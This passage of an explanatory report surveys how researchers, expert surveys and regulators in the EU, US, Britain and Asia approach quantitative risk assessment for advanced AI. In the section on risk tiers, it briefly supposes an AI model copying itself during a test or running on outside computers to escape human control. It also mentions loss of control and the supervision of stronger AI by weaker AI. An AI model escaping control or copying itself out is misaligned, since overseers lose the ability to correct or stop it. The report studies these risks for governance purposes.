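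The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. It fell to 12% if organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates as if the risks were independent, because they probably aren't. Treating the 18 risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

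Hundreds of experts gave such probabilities in the survey, but the researchers didn't ask whether they consider the numbers sound. Some experts seem willing to answer a question they think is badly framed. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, which none of the survey's categories of harm covered. Several experts rated it anyway and explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a judgement about the risk. People who think such probabilities are worthless may also have ignored the invitation. Of the 826 invited experts whose responses the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey.

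The survey defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. This equates one death with $100,000 in losses, so an expert thinking about money would call harm catastrophic much sooner than one thinking about deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. The averages can also hide disagreement. If four experts say 5% and one says 90%, the average is 22%. The panel disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

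Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. But they also argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That argument works only if the figures are roughly right, and a summary of expert belief may not be.

Neither survey can show how countries differ. In the 2023 survey, 33 respondents agreed to be named, and none of them listed an Asian institution. In the Delphi study, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and about 57 came from elsewhere. Only 34 experts rated the risk with the fewest responses, and about seven of them came from outside those two regions if the proportions were the same.

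### The Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists research priorities in AI safety. It came out of a conference that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The eight researchers who planned it included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed, as did people from government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea.

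All of them spoke as individuals, so we can't infer the views of the Chinese government or other researchers in China from Xue's and Zhang's names on the document. The same is true of Singapore, although two of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for a Singaporean government agency.

The *Singapore Consensus* defines the goal of risk assessment as understanding how severe and how likely a harm is, much as Kaplan and Garrick did. It calls quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open area of research. It lists probabilistic risk assessment, event trees and the Delphi method as techniques that are common in other fields but not yet widely used for AI.

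The 2025 International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence that Bengio chaired and 33 governments backed. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early precautions may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. The Singapore contributors recommend techniques such as risk modelling because they can address harms that haven't happened yet.

The contributors also want better measurement because it would reduce the need for large safety margins. Suppose a regulator accepts a risk of up to one in 1,000, and the best estimate for a new system is one in 5,000. If that estimate could be ten times too low, the true risk might be one in 500, and a cautious regulator would refuse the system. If better measurement cut the possible error to a factor of three, the risk would be at most about one in 1,700, and the regulator could approve it. Developers therefore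 have a commercial reason to support the research.

The document expresses reservations about every method in this field. It traces the usual approaches to quantitative risk assessment to the insurance industry and warns that they work best for harms that can be priced, and can miss harms that arise when several risks interact. Current tests can't rule out that a model has a given harmful capability. Proofs and safety bounds might one day provide the kind of assurance that exists for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but with present models and methods they can't provide strong assurance about how the most advanced systems will behave.

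The judgement about proofs is the most telling because leading advocates of formal guarantees worked on the document, and they had reason to present the approach as more mature than it was. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark helped to plan the document, and Dalrymple contributed to it. Progress since then has mostly been in writing proofs about software.

By the same reasoning, the document's support for quantitative risk assessment deserves less weight. Its listed contributors include Siméon Campos of SaferAI and Richard Mallah of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, whose organisations develop such methods, but not Narayanan and Kapoor. The drafters also looked for points of broad consensus, which tends to leave out disagreements. Calling something a research priority is also a weak endorsement, because someone who doubts that anyone can estimate the risk of losing control of AI may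 still want researchers to try.

The *Singapore Consensus* quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly. Some consider it implausible within the next several years, while others think it likely. The *Singapore Consensus* treats this disagreement as a reason to improve the methods. One approach it calls promising is to estimate the probability that each strategy for controlling AI would succeed. Its example is work at MIT on whether less capable AI systems can supervise more capable ones. Tegmark's Compton constant also depends on the answer to that question.

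Researchers from rival countries could agree on this much partly because safety methods offer little competitive advantage. The contributors compare these methods to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share, and suggest that companies and countries might also cooperate on risk thresholds. Agreeing on a threshold is harder than agreeing on how to measure a risk, because a shared threshold can stop one side from releasing a system.

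### Meetings about risk modelling

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative organised a smaller meeting that discussed in more detail how developers should use numbers. Experts from government, industry, academia and civil society discussed risk tiers, which are categories of expected harm that each require certain precautions. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on the discussion.

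The memo favours estimating likelihood and severity wherever possible. If the uncertainty is too large, developers should define the tiers with scenarios instead. The top tier would be the full scenario, and the lower tiers would be partial versions of it. For an AI that escapes human control, a lower tier might be a model that tries to copy itself during a test, and a higher tier might be a model that manages to keep running on outside computers. If scenarios don't work either, developers should fall back on capability thresholds.

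Caputo and colleagues think cyberattack risk is particularly well suited to quantitative assessment. Past attacks provide a baseline, and organisations already report incidents. Attackers are also likely to use AI against weak systems before they can use it against strong ones, so small losses should give some warning of large ones. By contrast, the possible outcomes of losing control of AI vary so much that their severity is hard to estimate. They see harm to fundamental rights or to the quality of public information as inherently qualitative.

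The Delphi study used the same five-level scale for harms to democracy and privacy as for deaths, and collected estimates as percentages. Four of the fifteen people who wrote *Risk Tiers* also co-wrote the study, and most of the study's authors took part as experts. Researchers can evidently help produce such estimates while doubting that these harms fit a quantitative framework.

The memo's order of preference is sensible, but it recommends numerical estimates mainly for familiar harms. For loss of control, which many of these researchers fear most, it expresses hope that the science will improve. The memo therefore supports using quantitative modelling to estimate misuse risk much more than to estimate the probability of extinction.

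Ziosi and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report as a summary of existing consensus on risks and practices, but find a lack of stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast. They distinguish three kinds of problem: those that researchers haven't solved, those where AI safety practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it. More research would help with the first kind, but the last is more likely to need money or regulation.

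They trace part of the conflict to standards written for narrower AI systems. These standards typically begin with a product's intended use, but Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have too many uses for that approach.

Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues did not agree even on which kind of diagram suits which risk. If one team modelled a cyberattack with an event tree and another used a Bayesian network, their results would be hard to compare. Participants broadly agreed that benchmarks should be designed for specific risk scenarios, but agreeing to that commits them to less than accepting the resulting estimates would.

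The time and expertise required also limit how many researchers have tried the methods. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take experts with a rare combination of skills up to a month of part-time work. Someone who approves of risk modelling in principle may never have built or checked a model, in which case their approval is weak evidence that the method works.

The same people took part in much of this work. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote *Risk Tiers*, both 2026 papers on open problems and the Delphi study. *Risk Tiers* shares seven of its fifteen authors with the paper by Ziosi and colleagues. One of the seven, Stephen Casper of MIT, also helped coordinate the writing of the *Singapore Consensus*. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four or five separate groups would be.

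### Individual researchers

Individuals disagree much more sharply than the joint statements suggest, even within a single country. In Australia, Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific" in a September 2026 article by the news agency AFP, carried by The New Indian Express. Yet the Delphi study, which collected percentages for 24 kinds of catastrophe, also has Australian ties. Its corresponding author works at the University of Queensland, and an Australian bank paid for it.

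Abbass objects to forecasts of doom. He did not mention models of cyberattack or other misuse, so there is little basis for calling him an opponent of risk modelling. He also urges governments to be "agile" in regulating AI. He believes that the situation is "still controllable", which is also a judgement about risk, and the article gives no more of a method for it than most people give for their p(doom).

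American researchers range from Tegmark, who wants companies to calculate a Compton constant, to Princeton's Narayanan and Kapoor, who would keep probabilities of extinction out of policy. Russell told AFP that he thinks human misuse of AI is the greater risk over the next year or two, and that governments should license AI as they do aviation and medicine. He compared two risks without putting a number on either. Many researchers may be more comfortable with such comparisons than with estimates of total risk, as the reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study were.

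European researchers disagree about what to ask for. SaferAI's researchers estimate the damage from misuse. Dalrymple, in Britain, has worked towards guarantees, while Häggström, in Sweden, stresses consent. In Canada, Bengio has looked for bounds on the probability of harm.

For researchers in China, joint work is clearer evidence of where they stand than individual statements. Besides Xue and Zhang, contributors to the *Singapore Consensus* included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, co-wrote the paper by Ziosi and colleagues, although its authors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory have also proposed their own risk management framework. Researchers in China are therefore helping to develop risk management for advanced AI,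 but their participation doesn't show whether Xue, Zhang or the others would trust a particular estimate or prefer a proof.

### Discipline and nationality

The split within countries suggests that a researcher's position depends more on their field than on their country. Jackson and colleagues trace AI risk modelling to five research traditions, whose researchers expect different kinds of answers. Nuclear engineers break an accident into events and estimate how likely each one is. Cybersecurity specialists have incident records and existing methods for calculating expected losses from them. Researchers who study AI catastrophes have mostly written scenarios without probabilities.

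The idea of "red lines" for AI comes partly from arms control, where countries have banned some weapons outright. A ban on chemical weapons doesn't depend on an estimate of how many people they would kill each year. Someone who thinks about AI in this way may consider a precise probability irrelevant, though an engineer may find a ban arbitrary without one.

Some survey evidence suggests that researchers' backgrounds are related to how worried they are about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many machine learning experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who know least about them are also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because learning the ideas makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn them. Someone who fears AI may still think that nobody can put a percentage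 on the danger, so these results don't show what researchers think of quantitative risk assessment.

Schuett and colleagues also found differences by employer. On their scale from −2 to 2, staff at AI companies gave the proposed safety practices an average of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Company staff differed from both other groups by a statistically significant amount, but the test seems to have treated every rating as if it came from a different person. If each person counted once, the test statistic for 25 company staff and 13 academics couldn't exceed 325, but the reported value is above 325,000. The groups also didn't differ significantly on any single statement, so the survey is only weak evidence that views vary by employer.

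A better survey could describe a specific decision, such as whether to release a model that is good at hacking, and ask researchers whether they would rely on a damage estimate, a safety bound, a safety case or a capability test. It could also ask the same question about extinction, and record each respondent's field and country. It would need about 93 respondents from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% acceptance in one and 70% in another. The Delphi study had fewer respondents than that from all countries outside Europe and North America combined.

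## Uptake by governments and standards bodies

Governments have begun to regulate advanced AI before researchers agree on how to measure its risks. The European Union, California and South Korea all require the largest developers to assess the dangers of their models, but none requires a numerical estimate of the probability of harm.

### What Europe's code requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to such models. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Bengio and other experts helped draft, sets out one way to comply.

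Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, the Code has 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, and that the European Commission draws on the Code when it judges their methods.

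Under the Code, a signatory first writes scenarios for each risk. It must then "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" to work out how the harm could come about, and "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so qualitative estimates are enough. One of the Code's examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", while another combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

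Suppose two companies both call an attack unlikely and expect it to cause €10 billion of damage if it happens. If one means 20% and the other means 0.1%, the expected damage is €2 billion for the first and €10 million for the second. Their reports would look the same, and the Code allows the format both would use.

The company also decides how much risk is acceptable. For the main risks, it must set tiers that are "measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and it can choose to add risk estimates to them. The Code therefore requires the company to measure the hazard but lets it describe the risk in words, a practice that risk modellers object to. The company must still justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and a risk model would be a natural way to do that.

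A company must also leave a safety margin that reflects, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". That accuracy will be hard to judge if the company has expressed likelihoods only in words. If it gives 40 possible incidents a 5% chance each and six of them happen, its estimates were probably too low, because it expected only two. If it had called all 40 "unlikely", it would have much less evidence of how accurate its estimates were.

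The Code comes closest to requiring a number in its rule that signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. These forecasts concern capability rather than harm, but many of the predicted dates should arrive within a few years, so officials could check which companies forecast well. Proofs are optional, since the Code lists techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" only as one example of a safeguard.

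Before releasing a model, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, and the public gets at most a summary. The report contains the company's risk estimates, its assumptions and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, so it resembles a safety case that lists its own possible defeaters.

### The undefined state of the art

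The Code's glossary describes the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It describes best practice as whatever methods AI providers accept as the best at the time, and neither description names a specific method.

This makes the requirement hard to enforce. If a company relied on capability tests and a written scenario, the AI Office could object that better methods exist. For cyberattacks, the obvious candidate is SaferAI's set of models, but SaferAI advises against using their exact results for decisions, so an official who fined a company for ignoring them would have a weak case. Under the Code, a company also need not use the state of the art if a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk, which is reasonable for a model that plainly lacks a dangerous capability.

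The Commission is paying researchers to develop some of the missing methods. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports a €9 million tender in six lots, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cybersecurity, loss of control, manipulation and wider social risks. A group led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI won the first lot. The group will supply the AI Office with threat models, benchmarks for the scenarios it identifies and assessments of leading AI models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, announces similar work on social risks in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

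These contracts may do more to define the state of the art than the glossary. If the AI Office had its own model of a biological attack, it could ask every company for estimates of the same steps. GovAI finds that companies' biological risk evaluations are currently hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

Other official work concerns tests and the people who run them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which would broaden the tests without estimating how likely harm is. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rule that a company must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external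 evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers the qualifications and independence of outside testers. A company could follow all of these rules and still have no good way to estimate the probability of harm.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports it. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names the Lead Scientific Adviser as Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" with Dalrymple. His appointment gives Brussels an adviser who knows formal methods, though it doesn't change what the Code requires.

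The office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, but reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

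Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These steps show the office is using its powers, but they haven't settled whether a verbal risk estimate can be too vague to comply.

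The AI Office has been stricter about comparisons with competitors' models. Some companies' frameworks let them relax their safeguards if a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model, because their own model would then add little risk. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the office said companies may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

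The office has good reason to be strict, because small increases in risk accumulate. If each release is allowed to add 20% to the risk left by the one before, five releases could raise it to about 2.5 times its original level. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards. Measuring uplift has the same problem when the baseline includes other companies' AI.

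CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the meeting also discussed how data on people's use of released models could complement tests before release. In a risk model, these data could replace some guesses about how many people attempt misuse and how often safeguards stop them.

### Severity limits in American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer assesses whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". The developer must also publish a summary of its assessment when it releases a model.

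The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon.

These figures set a threshold for severity but not for probability. On a risk curve like Kaplan and Garrick's, the law fixes a point on the damage axis but not the maximum height of the curve at that point. "Material" presumably excludes a one-in-a-trillion chance, but the law gives no probability figure. The American rule for aircraft, by contrast, sets both the event and its highest acceptable rate.

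A severity limit alone can also direct attention to the smaller expected harm. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of causing an incident that kills 40 people, injures nobody else and does little property damage. Another has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an incident that kills 60. The first model would cause 20 deaths on average and the second 0.06. Yet the first incident falls outside the definition, while the law covers the second if a court considers a one-in-1,000 chance material.

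Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any. METR (2025) has drawn up a template framework based on both SB 53 and the European Code. One document may therefore serve both, and it doesn't have to include any probabilities of harm.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Enforcing that ban would have required judging how likely the harm was. The governor signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Illinois legislators have also taken up the subject in SB 315.

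US federal guidance is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, describes risk as a combination of probability and consequences. It accepts quantitative, qualitative and mixed methods, and doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also commissions tests. SecureBio (2026) reports that the centre hired it to develop biological threat evaluations before the European Commission did. The US and the EU could obtain similar evidence despite their different laws.

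### Britain and Asia

Britain has no general law requiring AI developers to assess catastrophic risk. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies and helps develop safety cases. Goemans and colleagues, some of them Institute staff, wrote a safety case template for arguing that a model can't help with cyberattacks. Another public body, ARIA, funds work on mathematical guarantees of safety.

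The British government uses probabilities for other dangers. Touzet and colleagues point to its National Risk Register, which places threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Each likelihood category covers a range of probabilities. The register shows that a government can publish rough probabilities of rare disasters without claiming to know them exactly, but it doesn't oblige AI companies to do the same.

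China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, is guidance rather than law. The revised version grades risk by how capable a system is and by where and how widely it is used, and doesn't require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

China does set numerical limits for a different kind of risk, unacceptable content such as discrimination and political material that the government prohibits. Under the same committee's 2024 security requirements for generative AI services, providers must test at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The test gives little information about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

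Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. Ziosi and colleagues class it, unlike the government's framework, as an independent proposal. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and lower "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Assessors judge a threat by considering the setting in which people use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which capabilities would make the harm possible.

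The laboratory has applied the framework to a range of leading models and found in 2025 that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. This practical use is an advantage over untried frameworks, but the results place models in zones based on tests and don't estimate how often harm would occur.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to report the results to the science ministry. Computing power is easier to measure than risk, but it is an even less direct indicator of harm than a capability test. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

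Japan's 2025 AI law promotes development and imposes no penalties for failing to assess catastrophic risk. Singapore offers voluntary guidance and testing tools. Christoph (2026) explains in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that both countries belong to an international network that works on evaluation methods, along with the EU, Britain, South Korea and the United States. He argues that companies will follow European requirements elsewhere if one set of documents satisfies several regulators. That would spread both the Code's requirement to estimate risk and its tolerance of qualitative estimates.

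### The Seoul commitments and formal standards

Much of this uptake began with voluntary commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers agreed to publish thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

The Seoul commitments let companies define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors, and most chose capabilities. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on AI safety. No one can punish a company for breaking its Seoul commitments, but the frameworks that companies wrote to meet them gave lawmakers a basis for later legislation.

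ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A company that followed ISO 31000 could study the risk to its profits and neglect the risk to the public. Ziosi and colleagues therefore give Guide 51 priority for the safety of advanced AI.

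The standards written specifically for AI, ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems, mainly address narrow AI systems. An auditor can certify that a company follows ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate shows that the company has a process for managing AI, not that its models are safe enough. IEC 31010 describes techniques such as fault trees, Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation and helps organisations choose among them, but it can't supply the probabilities for AI.

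European standards bodies are also writing a risk management standard for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and medical devices. The standard won't settle how to assess general-purpose models, whose providers can rely on the Code until a suitable European standard exists.

| Instrument | Legal force | Probability of harm must be a number? | Who checks | Use so far |
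|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Binding law, voluntary Code | No | AI Office | Information requests since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | No | Attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | No | State financial regulator and attorney general | Starts January 2027 |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | No | The organisation itself | Published 2023 |
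| British safety-case work | Voluntary | No | AI Security Institute, by agreement | Templates and model tests |
| China's official framework | Guidance | No | No dedicated enforcer | Revised 2025 |
| Shanghai and Concordia framework | Voluntary | No | The developer itself | Tests of leading models in 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding | No | Science ministry | In force since January 2026, fines delayed |
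| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | No | No enforcer | Company frameworks |

### What holds adoption back

Governments require numerical risk estimates from some industries. Touzet and colleagues cite banking, where supervisors can compare the estimates with long records of losses. A regulator who demanded the probability of an AI-enabled epidemic would mostly get expert judgement, and two honest companies could give answers that differed by a factor of ten. That is a good reason not to set a risk threshold yet, but a weaker reason to accept purely qualitative assessments, since a regulator could ask for a range and the reasoning behind it, starting with cyberattacks, where there is a baseline.

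There are also few people to do the work. The Code names four main risks. If each needed ten scenarios, and each scenario took a month of part-time work, as SaferAI's can, the full set would take 40 months of part-time work. Much of it would need revising whenever a new model changed what attackers could do.

The same specialists therefore fill many roles. Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote papers on risk management and risk thresholds, were vice-chairs of the groups that drafted the Code. SaferAI belongs to the group that advises the AI Office on biological and similar threats. It also won a public contract without competition in October 2025, on the grounds that only it could provide the services, according to the British procurement site Find a Tender. This overlap spreads expertise quickly but leaves few qualified outsiders to find mistakes.

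Much of the necessary data is confidential, and companies and governments each hold only part of it. The Code gives the AI Office access to companies' full frameworks, but the published summaries may leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken safeguards. A detailed model of a biological attack could help an attacker, so there are good reasons for this secrecy, but independent researchers can't check an estimate without seeing its inputs. Jackson and colleagues suggest tiered disclosure, in which, for example, a regulator would see everything, approved auditors would see most of it and the public would see the main assumptions and results.

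Liability gives companies another reason to avoid numbers. If a company writes that its model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the disaster happens, the victims' lawyers will quote the figure, whereas the word "unlikely" is easier to defend. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that assurance doesn't extend to risk estimates. Legislators could extend it to estimates made in good faith, but they would have to ensure that a company couldn't escape responsibility by disclosing a high risk and then ignoring it.

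Auditors may also depend on the companies they audit. The Code requires outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. But if a company searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, it may proceed without one, as long as it allows for the added uncertainty. This exception could matter a great deal because the field has so few specialists. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise on "embedded" evaluations, which might give evaluators better access to a company's models but could make it harder for them to stay independent.

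Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a limit set in advance. Modelling and auditing need more specialists and better methods. To set the limit, a legislature or regulator must decide what probability of a given harm is acceptable, which neither the EU nor California has done.
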